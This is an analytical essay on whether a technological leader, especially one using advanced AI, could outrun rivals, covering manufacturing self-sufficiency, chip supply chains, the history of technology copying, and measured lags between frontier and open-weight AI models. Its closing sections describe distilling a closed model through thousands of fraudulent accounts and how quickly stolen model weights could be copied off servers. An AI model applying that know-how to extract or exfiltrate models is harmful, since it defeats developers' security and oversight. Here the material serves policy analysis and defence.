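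The balance of power depends more on whether parts cross a border than on how far they travel. A large country could have one enormous steelworks, one chip plant and one of everything else, hundreds of miles apart, and still need nothing from abroad. Hanson's points about scale are good reasons to doubt that a household or laboratory could be self-sufficient, but much weaker reasons to doubt that a continent could.

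### Closure and the last few per cent

*Closure* is the share of a production system's inputs that it can make itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) applies the idea to matter, energy and information. A system with full closure in all three could take what it needs from its surroundings and copy itself without outside help.

In 1980 a NASA team studied a factory that could copy itself on the Moon. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) describes how it would mine the soil, refine it, make parts, and assemble them into useful products or complete new factories. It would have to make every part it contained, in large enough numbers and fast enough. This is hard because engineers who fill a gap by adding a machine must then find a way to make that machine's parts as well. Vontiesenhausen and Darbro set out a 20-year programme to develop and demonstrate such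 a system in *Self-replicating systems*, a 1980 NASA memorandum, but nobody has built one.

Closure also depends on what the surroundings supply. The NASA team imagined a row of robots, each complete except for a fuse. A working robot that puts a fuse into its neighbour has in a sense reproduced, although someone else did nearly all the work. A country that assembles computers from imported chips is in much the same position.

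Other studies of the period found that a lunar factory could get 90 to 96% of its mass from the Moon. Engineers sometimes call the remainder "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that the human body needs in small amounts but cannot make. If a factory gets a fraction *c* of its mass locally (its closure by mass), a tonne of imported parts is enough for 1/(1 − *c*) tonnes of factory, which is 10 tonnes at 90% closure, 25 at 96% and 100 at 99%.

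Until closure is complete, imports can limit growth. Freitas and Merkle report estimates that a partly self-replicating lunar factory might weigh between 15 and 107 tons and double in size every 90 days. At that rate, a 100-tonne factory would grow to about 1,700 tonnes in a year and 28,000 in two. But if it had 96% closure, so that 4% of its new mass had to be imported, and received only 4 tonnes of parts a year, it could add at most 100 tonnes a year and would weigh at most 300 tonnes after two years. A stockpile would not postpone the problem for long. If the factory doubled every 90 days, 40 tonnes of parts would last about ten months and 400 tonnes about twenty.

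The mass of the missing parts is also a poor guide to how hard they are to make, since they tend to be light but require heavy equipment. Making a few ounces of microchips takes many tons of machinery. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine would need 24 days to produce its own weight in chips. They calculate that a molecular arm designed by Drexler could make its own weight in nanomachinery in about 4 seconds. Nobody has built such an arm, but if these arms worked, chips would no longer be a special obstacle.

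To show that full closure is possible, Freitas and Merkle cite the observation that American factories, taken together, can produce more factories. This is less convincing now that they buy chips and machine tools from abroad, though it still holds for the world as a whole. Freitas and Merkle also cite Henry Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which turned iron ore and coal into finished cars. But Ford's plantations in Brazil never supplied much rubber, and a plant that makes every part of a car does not necessarily make its own machinery.

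### The chip supply chain

Chips are also among the hardest goods for a country to supply for itself today. Vernon, in *Manufacturing and the US Economy*, explains that their production is global because chip plants keep gaining from greater scale long after most factories have stopped, and because chips are very cheap to ship. A few sites can therefore serve everyone. Gwern, in *Slowing Moore's Law*, treats this concentration as a weak point, because states could disrupt or regulate the few expensive plants on which progress in computing depends.

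The tightest bottleneck is lithography, the step that prints a circuit's pattern onto silicon. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells machines that print with it. ASML depends on mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both in Germany. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses ASML's machines to make around nine-tenths of the most advanced processors, which no factory in the Netherlands can make.

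In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association estimated that giving each major region its own complete chip supply chain would take at least $1 trillion of initial investment and raise chip prices by 35 to 65%. The United States has attempted a small part of this. Congress provided $39 billion in 2022 to subsidize chip factories. TSMC announced a $12 billion plant in Arizona in 2020, began volume production there in late 2024, and by March 2025 had raised its planned investment in the state to $165 billion. About a year after production began in Arizona, TSMC's plants in Taiwan started making chips two generations more advanced. The Arizona plant also relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML.

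China has tried to produce more of the chip supply chain itself because American and Dutch export controls gave it little choice. In 2024 it set up its third state investment fund for chips, worth about $47 billion. By 2023 its largest chipmaker, SMIC, could make fairly advanced phone processors with older imported lithography machines, though this takes more steps and costs more. According to press reports from December 2025, a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine that produced the right light but had not yet made a working chip. China's position is close to Yudkowsky's picture of a country that can make nearly everything except one last expensive part.

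A trillion dollars is about 1% of one year's world output, so a rich leader could afford it. Gaining the know-how takes longer. Hanson remarked in 2008 that manufacturers often don't really know how they achieve their quality. Intel used to copy successful chip plants in minute detail because its engineers could not be sure which details mattered. AI that could work this out would shorten the delay. Until then, AI developers depend on the chipmakers more heavily than Yudkowsky foresaw. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that he greatly overrated clever algorithms and underrated additional computing power.

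AI would also need robots to build and run the plants. In Asterisk's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one participant considers robots' brains a bigger obstacle than their bodies. The other would not be surprised if AI were clever enough within ten years but had too few robots to operate. Production is around 10,000 robots a year, according to the debate. If it doubled every year, it would pass 10 million after a decade.

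Hanson's argument depends on a closed economy remaining far less capable than a connected one as technology advances, while Yudkowsky's depends on that gap becoming small for whoever first automates both manufacturing and research. So far, the trend in chipmaking favors Hanson's argument. Around 2001, about twenty companies could make the most advanced chips of the day, and by 2025 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could. A general-purpose factory that made good chips at a competitive price would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's argument.

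### Why minds trade at all

Trading partners also supply knowledge, and *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* argues that advanced AI would not need them to get it. People specialize because each has one brain and one working life, and nobody can copy a lawyer's training into a doctor's head. An AI system could pass on a skill by copying the numbers that store it. According to the essay, the best general models already do nearly every task better than models built for that task alone, and new general models soon absorb whatever a specialist model achieved. The essay therefore questions why such minds would stay separate enough to trade. Yudkowsky made the related point in 2008 that a thousand scientists who talk to each other are not equivalent to one mind that has read all their papers and can connect the contents directly, just as four chimpanzees are not equivalent to one human.

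The essay's readers objected that a model can be the best at every task without being ready for all of them at once, because it needs the relevant documents and instructions for each job and can consider only a limited amount of text at a time. If copies go on learning separately, they may also change so much that one can't use what another has learned. The author replied that most jobs involve little private knowledge, since people become competent in them within six months to three years, and that a copy could pass on a summary of what it had learned. Neither side settled whether the number of situations worth knowing about grows faster than a model's capacity to learn them.

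One model could replace the specialists and still divide the work among its copies. A copy would not need practice to become skilled, but it would save time by staying with a job whose details it already knew. Like colleagues in a firm, the copies would not have to trade with one another. How much of the economy one model could absorb then depends on what limits the size of a firm.

Ronald Coase explained in 1937 that firms exist because using a market is costly, since someone has to find out prices and negotiate contracts. A firm grows until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as making it in the market, and the internal cost rises with size as managers make more mistakes. AI could reduce both costs. If it cut the cost of coordinating a task internally from 8 to 2, and the cost of arranging to buy the same work from 10 to 1, a firm that used to do the task itself should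 start buying it. Anyone predicting that one system will absorb the rest therefore has to show that AI improves internal coordination by more than it improves markets, not just that it coordinates well internally.

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much useful knowledge consists of short-lived local facts, such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine, which no central office can collect in time. Prices let people respond to facts they don't know. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economize without having to learn which mine has closed. An AI system could read far more reports than any ministry, but if its copies also did the work, there would be far more to report. Suppose the system can handle a million times as much information as a human planning office, but the economy it runs generates ten million times as much. Central planning would then be ten times harder. By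 Hayek's argument, one system could replace the market only if its capacity to collect and use local information grew faster than the information itself.

Hanson expects a huge AI system to have enormous internal coordination problems, as large firms do. Some reply that training adjusts every part of a neural network towards one objective, which no chief executive can do to employees. If the training worked, that could remove conflicts of interest, but copies with identical goals could still duplicate each other's work or act on old information. AIs with rival owners would also still have conflicts of interest. One reader of the left-brain essay asked how an AI could be sure that learned numbers received from another AI served its own interests, since even ordinary software from outside carries that risk.

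The owner of an AI model with every human skill would still be short of materials and equipment. The model might have the skill to build an EUV machine, but until it had built one, its owner would have to buy from ASML.

A developer could test the claim about knowledge directly by letting thousands of copies of a model work in different companies for a year, merging what they learned into a single model, and comparing that model with each copy at the copy's own job. If the merged model matched them all at no greater cost, the case for one mind replacing many would be much stronger. If it performed worse or lost older skills, there would still be a reason to keep minds separate. The behavior of AI companies is also evidence. If absorbing specialists is profitable, the companies with the best models should increasingly do the work they now buy from others.

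## How technology spreads from leaders to followers

A leader that needed no trading partners could still lose its lead if rivals copied its technology. Economists have measured how much copying costs and how long it takes, mostly for ordinary manufactured goods. Rivals usually learn about an invention within a year or two, but many countries still make little use of technologies that reached them generations ago.

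### How rivals find out

The simplest way to get a technology is to buy it. A firm or country can buy the finished product, a licence to make it, or a whole factory along with engineers to start it up. If nobody will sell, it can take a product apart to see how it works (reverse engineering), hire people who helped to develop it, read the developers' papers and patents, or spy.

English manufacturers used espionage to learn how Italians spun silk by machine. According to AllAboutLean, a website about manufacturing, Thomas Cotchett built a water-powered silk mill in 1702, could not get the machinery to work properly, and went out of business in 1712. By the usual account, his employee John Lombe then took a job in an Italian mill and secretly drew its machines. A large mill on the Italian pattern was running in Derby by about 1721. The Italian engineer Vittorio Zonca had published drawings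 of such a machine in 1607, and an Oxford library owned a copy of his book, but drawings were evidently of limited use to people who had never seen the machine run.

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 American research managers to rate ways of learning about a competitor's new product on a scale from 1 to 7, according to how well they worked. Doing one's own research scored highest, averaging 5.0, followed by reverse engineering at 4.8 and buying a licence at 4.6. Hiring the competitor's researchers, reading publications and reading patents each scored about 4. For production processes, which a rival cannot buy and take apart, reverse engineering scored only 4.1. A firm's own research helps it copy because it needs people who already work on similar problems to understand what a competitor has done.

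Rivals also learn from the mere fact that an invention works. Suppose a machine has ten possible designs, each of which costs $10 million to test, and success would bring in $200 million. If engineers think there is only a 20% chance that any of the designs will work, each test has about a 2% chance of success and is worth about $4 million, so nobody should start. Once a competitor has succeeded, everyone knows that one of the designs works. A firm that didn't know which one could test them in random order and expect to spend $55 million finding it, compared with $10 million if it knew the right design.

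### What copying costs and how long it takes

Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, describes the first empirical study of imitation costs, which he and two colleagues published in 1981. They gathered data on 48 new products from major firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Competitors had already imitated 34 of the products, and for the other 14 the innovating firms estimated how much imitation would cost and how long it would take. The costs covered every stage from research to building a plant and starting to market the product, including inventing around any patent. On average, imitators spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long.

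Costs varied widely around these averages. For about half of the products, imitators' costs were either below 40% or above 90% of the innovator's. For one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience that no patent revealed. In *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change*, Mansfield cites Du Pont's nylon as a product that would have been extremely difficult to imitate legally.

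Patents gave only limited protection. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. By the firms' median estimate, a patent raised the cost of imitation by 11%. The figure was about 30% for drugs, because a chemist can often work out cheaply what a drug contains. Leading firms also take technology abroad themselves. According to Mansfield, about 75% of the technologies that American multinationals transferred to their subsidiaries in developed countries between 1969 and 1978 were less than five years old, up from about 27% earlier in the 1960s.

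In 1985, Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how soon their rivals learned about their plans and new technology. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and detailed information about how a new product or process worked generally leaked out within about a year.

The length of a lead therefore depends heavily on when rivals can start work. Suppose an innovation takes five years to develop and a rival can copy it in 70% of that time, or three and a half years. A rival that could start as soon as it heard of the project, 18 months in, would finish at the same time as the innovator. A rival that had to wait for the details until a year after the launch would finish four and a half years late. Citation lags are similar in length. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* finds that ideas most often take 3.3 years to pass from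 one firm to another in science and 4.8 years in technology.

Major inventions cost more to copy than minor ones. Levin and colleagues asked managers in 127 industries what it would cost to duplicate a competitor's innovation. For a typical unpatented product, the median answer in 67 industries was at most half the innovator's cost. For a major patented product, the median was more than three-quarters of the innovator's cost in 93 industries, and in another 12 it was that nobody could duplicate the product in time. An invention big enough to upset the balance of power would be a major one, so Mansfield's average of 65% is probably too low for it. But rivals would also have much more reason to pay for the copy.

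### Why followers catch up and then stop

In *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth*, Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1997) model how cheap copying affects whole economies. A leading country invents new kinds of goods, and a following country can either copy them or invent its own. While many goods remain uncopied, the follower can choose the easiest ones, and copying costs less than inventing. Investment there earns a high return, so the follower invests heavily and grows faster than the leader. As it runs out of easy goods to copy, copying becomes more expensive and the return falls. The follower's growth slows until it matches the leader's, and the follower then stays a fixed proportion behind.

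Close to that final position, the follower's growth rate is approximately

g = g₀ + μ ln(R*/R)

Here g₀ is the leader's growth rate, R is the follower's technology as a fraction of the leader's, R* is the fraction at which it will settle, and μ is the speed of catching up. Suppose the leader grows by 2% a year, μ is 0.02, and the follower starts at 20% of the leader's level and will settle at 80%. The follower's technology grows by 4.8% a year at first. After 35 years it has reached 40% of the leader's level and grows by 3.4% a year, and after 70 years it is at 57% and grows by 2.7% a year.

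Conditions in the follower, such as how well its laws protect investors, determine where it ends up relative to the leader. If those conditions are good enough, the follower can run out of things to copy, begin to invent, and take over as leader. Copying can also slow the leader down. Barro and Sala-i-Martin point out that where property rights in ideas are weak, leaders have too little incentive to invent and followers have too much incentive to copy.

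The historical evidence supports the model's prediction that followers catch up only part of the way. *Technological Diffusion, Conditional Convergence, and Economic Growth* finds strong evidence that technology spreads, but also lasting differences in productivity that it attributes to geography and institutions. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examines 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, although newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

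Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separate the date when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively people use it afterwards. For example, two countries might both import their first tractors in 1925, but one might end up with a tractor on every farm and the other with one for every hundred farms. Over two centuries, the difference between rich and poor countries in arrival dates shrank, while the difference in intensity of use grew. Late arrival explains a significant part of the growing income gap in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use explains the growing gap in the twentieth. In an earlier version of the paper, they calculated that the two factors together account for 80% of the divergence in incomes since 1820.

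These calculations rely on a model of growth, and bad government or poor schools could keep a country from using technology intensively while also making it poor in other ways. The distinction still matters for the balance of power, because a country with a few of every modern machine has adopted the same technologies as a country with millions of them but cannot rival it.

### Britain's machines

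Britain tried for more than a century to keep its industrial skills at home. In 1719 Parliament made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for jobs abroad, and an emigrant who ignored an order to return could lose his property and his rights as a subject. In 1774 it banned the export of machinery for making cotton and linen. It lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the last controls on machinery in 1843.

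Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, had memorized the machine designs when he sailed to the United States in 1789. Rhode Island merchants already owned British-style spinning machines but could not get them to work well. Slater rebuilt the machines, and they were spinning cotton by the end of 1790. About ten years later, the Lancashire mechanic William Cockerill was building textile machinery in what is now Belgium. By 1825, according to the historian David Landes, at least 2,000 skilled British workers were on the Continent.

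Paul Bairoch (1982), in *International Industrialization Levels from 1750 to 1980*, estimated how world manufacturing output was divided:

| Share of world manufacturing | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4.3% | 9.5% | 19.9% | 22.9% | 18.5% | 13.6% |
| United States | 0.8% | 2.4% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 23.6% | 32.0% |
| Germany | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 13.2% | 14.8% |
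| India | 19.7% | 17.6% | 8.6% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Britain's share of world output was always smaller. In *The World Economy* (2001), Angus Maddison put it at about 5% in 1820, 9% in 1870, 8% in 1913 and 3% in 1998.

Slater's mill did not end Britain's lead. Britain's share of world manufacturing rose for another 90 years, including nearly four decades after Parliament lifted the last controls. When the share fell, British output was still growing, but American and German output was growing faster. The United States and Germany also did much more than copy, and by 1900 Germany was well ahead of Britain in dyes and other chemicals.

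By 1913 manufacturing output per head was only about a tenth higher in the United States than in Britain, but the United States had more than twice as many people. Once technology had spread, the larger country produced more. A leader would be harder to overtake in this way if it were already large or could build AI workers faster than its rivals.

India's share collapsed over the same period, although British engineers and machines could enter the country freely by the end of that period. Two large countries caught up with Britain, which was enough to end its dominance of manufacturing even though most of the world remained behind.

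### The atomic bomb

The United States guarded the atomic bomb far more closely than Britain had guarded its spinning machines, but its monopoly lasted only four years. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. A month before the Soviet test, American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date for it. The destruction of Hiroshima had shown everyone that a bomb would work, and within days the American government published a general account of how its scientists had made one. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of it, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union only a year or two.

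President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Lack of knowledge about bomb design explains little of the difference. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources, and they had a credible design within about three years. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are much harder to obtain than a design. The plants that produced them took more than four-fifths of the money the United States spent on its wartime bomb project, while Los Alamos, where the bombs were designed, took about 4%.

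Many countries could have afforded such plants but chose not to build bombs. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

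The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the main terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while adding thousands of warheads to their arsenals. Rivals that cannot keep a technology from each other may still cooperate to keep it from everyone else. In this case, the result was a world with a few nuclear powers, which is still multipolar.

### From a lag in time to a gap in output

A lag of four years matters little to an economy that takes decades to double, but it would matter a great deal to one that doubled every year. Suppose that the leader's output doubles every D years, and a follower traces the same path L years later. The follower now produces what the leader produced L years ago. The leader has doubled L/D times since then, so it is ahead by a factor of

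2^(L/D)

With a lag of four months, the leader's output is about 1% higher than the follower's if output doubles every 20 years, 26% higher if it doubles every year, and 16 times as high if it doubles every month. With a lag of four years, like the one between the American and Soviet bombs, the leader's output would be 15% higher if output doubles every 20 years and 16 times as high if it doubles every year.

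If the growth rate changes over time, the gap is the factor by which the leader has grown during the last L years, so it shrinks when the leader slows down, even if the follower never shortens the lag. The formula assumes that the follower eventually gets everything the leader has. If only part of the leader's progress reaches the follower, the gap can keep widening.

Faster growth widens the gap between leader and follower only if the lag shrinks proportionally less than the doubling time. Mansfield found that copying takes a certain fraction of the time that inventing takes, so a technology that sped up all research might speed up copying as well. With a lag of two years and a doubling time of 20 years, the leader produces 7% more than the follower. If everything happened 20 times as fast, the doubling time would be one year and the lag about five weeks, and the leader would still be 7%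 ahead. But if one of the two years went on building power stations and training people, and this part did not speed up, the lag would be a little over a year and the leader would produce about twice as much as the follower.

The gap that rapid growth would open between leaders and followers depends on the slowest steps in copying. Anyone who obtains a copy of an AI model and has enough chips can run it the same day, while someone who steals the plans for a steelworks still has to build it.

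### Late adopters of AI

*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, models how a lag would affect poor countries if AI greatly accelerated growth in rich ones. It starts with Mali, where income per head was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today.

The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks, each of which either people or machines perform. If machines perform a fraction f of the tasks, output is

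Y = (K/f)^f × (N/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

where K is the stock of machines and N is the number of workers. Growth speeds up as f rises, since a country can build more machines but not more workers. Coefficient Giving assumes that leading economies take 15 years to move from today's level of automation to full automation, at which point they grow by 18% a year. Poor countries go through the same process ten years later.

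One reason for the delay is that automation saves the most money where wages are high. In Coefficient Giving's example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. If the cost of robots halved every three years, they would become worth buying in Lilongwe about 15 years later than in Seattle. Poor countries also pay higher interest rates, have less reliable electricity, and have fewer factories that could use robots. More of their output comes from farming and mining, which AI will probably automate later than office work.

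The ten-year figure is a judgement based partly on Comin and Mestieri's data. Poor countries got the internet about six years later than rich ones, and personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years later. But smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa, even though they are much cheaper than industrial robots.

Coefficient Giving applies the model to the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries other than China. After 25 years, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag. The lag formula gives almost the same result, since ten years of growth at 18% multiply output by 5.2. The lost income has a present value of about $1.2 quadrillion, or eleven years of current world output. Each year cut from the lag would be worth about $42.6 trillion.

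These results depend on robots taking over most physical work as well as AI taking over office work. If robots did not, poor countries could specialize in physical work and sell the products to rich ones. Coefficient Giving concedes that its argument would then matter much less. It also acknowledges that most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to growth.

The assumed fixed lag of ten years could be too short or too long. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected that many followers never completed earlier industrial revolutions. The few that caught up began by exporting goods made with cheap labour, and AI may prevent others from doing the same by automating those jobs. Coefficient Giving agrees that assuming full catch-up is probably too optimistic. AI could also shorten the lag by replacing scarce expertise, such as the chemical engineers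 a Nigerian plant might lack, but Coefficient Giving doubts that this would be enough to overcome high costs and missing infrastructure.

The lag would also be shorter if machines became cheaper more quickly. In the model, a country whose costs are ten times less favourable waits ten years if the cost of machines halves every three years, but only 3.3 years if it halves every year. At 18% growth, the shorter wait would reduce the gap from fivefold to 1.7-fold. This helps only where the price of machines is the obstacle, since cheaper robots would not by themselves give a country reliable courts or a port.

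The fivefold gap would remain if growth stayed fast everywhere after the transition, but the followers would close it within about ten years if the leaders' growth fell back to its old rate. Coefficient Giving thinks the followers could catch up while growth remained fast only if that growth came from ideas that anyone can copy freely, and it expects much of the gain from AI to come from expensive machines.

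At the model's starting income of $4,200 per person, the 5.4 billion people outside the leading economies produce about a fifth of world output. If the leading economies pulled ahead by another factor of five, that share would fall to about 5%. Countries such as India and Nigeria would then have much less economic weight, even if they were far richer than they are now. But Coefficient Giving counts China among the leading economies, so this gap would not open between China and the United States.

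## How quickly AI capabilities spread between developers

AI capabilities have spread among developers much faster than machines and factories usually spread among countries. In 2026 the followers were three to eight months behind the leaders, depending on who measured the lag and how. Most estimates measure how long open-weight models take to match the best *closed* models, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls. Researchers make this comparison because the best model has nearly always been closed.

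### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research organization Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were four months behind the best models. They used Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many standard tests of AI models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the open-weight model with the highest score and found the last date on which the best model then available was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, they recalculated the index on many random resamples of the data, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of them.

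That rule is generous. If the open-weight model must score higher outright, the lag is six months. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart, so six months is probably the better figure.

Two government bodies run their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute concentrates on hacking, and the tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) were 70 short tasks and some longer attacks on simulated company networks. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, also covers science, mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. It estimates each model's ability θ and each task's difficulty δ together, assuming that the model solves the task with probability

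1/(1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI has a method for comparing models that have not all taken the same tests. It has applied the method to two open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek V4 Pro and, in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2.

Two newer estimates date from the second half of 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking. Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different general index and counted the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it.

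| Estimate | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months, on hacking |
| Barry, second half of 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months, on hacking |
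| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (American) | 6 months |

The lag between leading developers and their followers shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's average for 2023 to October 2025 was three months, slightly less than its figure for 2026. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in hacking for models released in 2025, so by its measure the lag had shortened.

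The lag also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer, Moonshot, released the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. All these figures give the age of closed models that followers have already matched, and followers may need longer to match today's best model. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will reproduce the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

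The leading model has also changed often. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Capabilities Index for about a year, until February 2024. The lead has changed 17 times since then, and the median leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. Lee counted models rather than companies, so some of the changes may be between models from the same company, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro outscored GPT-5.4 Pro after seven weeks.

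In an earlier comparison of countries, Epoch AI found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

### How followers catch up

The easiest way for a developer to catch up is to read what others have published. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which answered hard questions much better than earlier models because it reasoned at length first. OpenAI hid most of the reasoning and did not explain how it had trained the model. But its rivals now knew that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched o1 with R1, which by Raschka's count came out 130 days after the preview. DeepSeek published its method, so anyone with enough chips could now use it. The company trained R1 by having it attempt mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer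 could check, and reinforcing the reasoning that led to correct answers.

A follower can also use distillation to copy a model whose developer publishes nothing. The follower sends the model many questions, stores the answers, and trains its own model to predict each successive word of those answers. This lets it imitate good answers without repeating the expensive trial and error the leader may have needed to produce them.

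In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each answer had 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the collection would have totaled 32 billion tokens. At $25 per million tokens, it would have cost $800,000, far less than training a leading model. Such models train on many trillions of tokens, but good worked examples late in training can improve a model far more than the same amount of ordinary text.

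Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress comes from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Their accusers are competitors with a stake in the dispute. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that American laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust exemption so they can cooperate against distillation and theft. Anthropic's numbers are evidence that someone copied its answers on a large scale, but they do not measure how much worse the Chinese models would have been without the copying.

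A follower cannot begin distilling a model until it has access to that model. A follower that relied on distillation alone would therefore always be behind by at least the time it took to collect the model's answers and train on them.

Employees who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million to leave its rivals. Since 1872, California, where most of the leading American laboratories are, has refused to enforce most noncompete agreements. Fewer people move between American and Chinese laboratories, but China has many researchers of its own. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree there, and a growing number stay to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

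Followers also benefit because reaching a given level of ability takes less computation over time. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, took about 11 times as many, though Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative. Kimi scored 148.2 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150.0. Models also become cheaper to run. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out five months later, cost $0.28. In a review of its work from 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leaders.

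AI developers share suppliers. When Nvidia releases a faster chip, every customer can buy it, so none gains a lasting lead from it. Google designs its own AI chips, but it also rents them to competitors, including Anthropic.

### What slows them down

The United States has tried to keep China out of this shared market. Since October 2022 it has banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. Many Chinese companies responded by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and in the autumn of 2026 the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on such rentals. Z.ai has delayed new models as a result, according to Tom's Hardware. DeepSeek is moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but these are much weaker. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200.

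Tom's Hardware expects the chip rules and better defences against distillation to lengthen the Chinese lag from between three and six months to as many as nine. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released that November, was only two months behind, which does not fit the forecast. But Moonshot had probably done much of the training before the new rules took effect, so models released in 2027 will be a better test.

Security matters because a thief can use a stolen model without doing further research. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At one megabit per second, the theft would take three months, giving the owner far more time to notice.

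A developer can also keep its best model from the public. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organizations, to find and repair flaws in their own software. In September OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests, and gave only a small group of testers access to its full abilities. CAISI's figures indicate how much ability such limits can withhold. On a test of writing programs that exploit flaws in the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview scored 57%, the public model Opus 4.8 scored 38% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. CAISI had switched off some of the American models' safeguards for the test, so ordinary users of Opus 4.8 would have got less help from it.

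Followers find it harder to copy an ability that they cannot observe. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model at hacking so far. But it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, on any of the 41 Chrome flaws in the test, while the leading American models did so on 20 of them on average. The Decoder suggested that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, might explain the gap. If Moonshot did learn from American models, it would have found few examples of such attacks, because the models' developers block requests for them.

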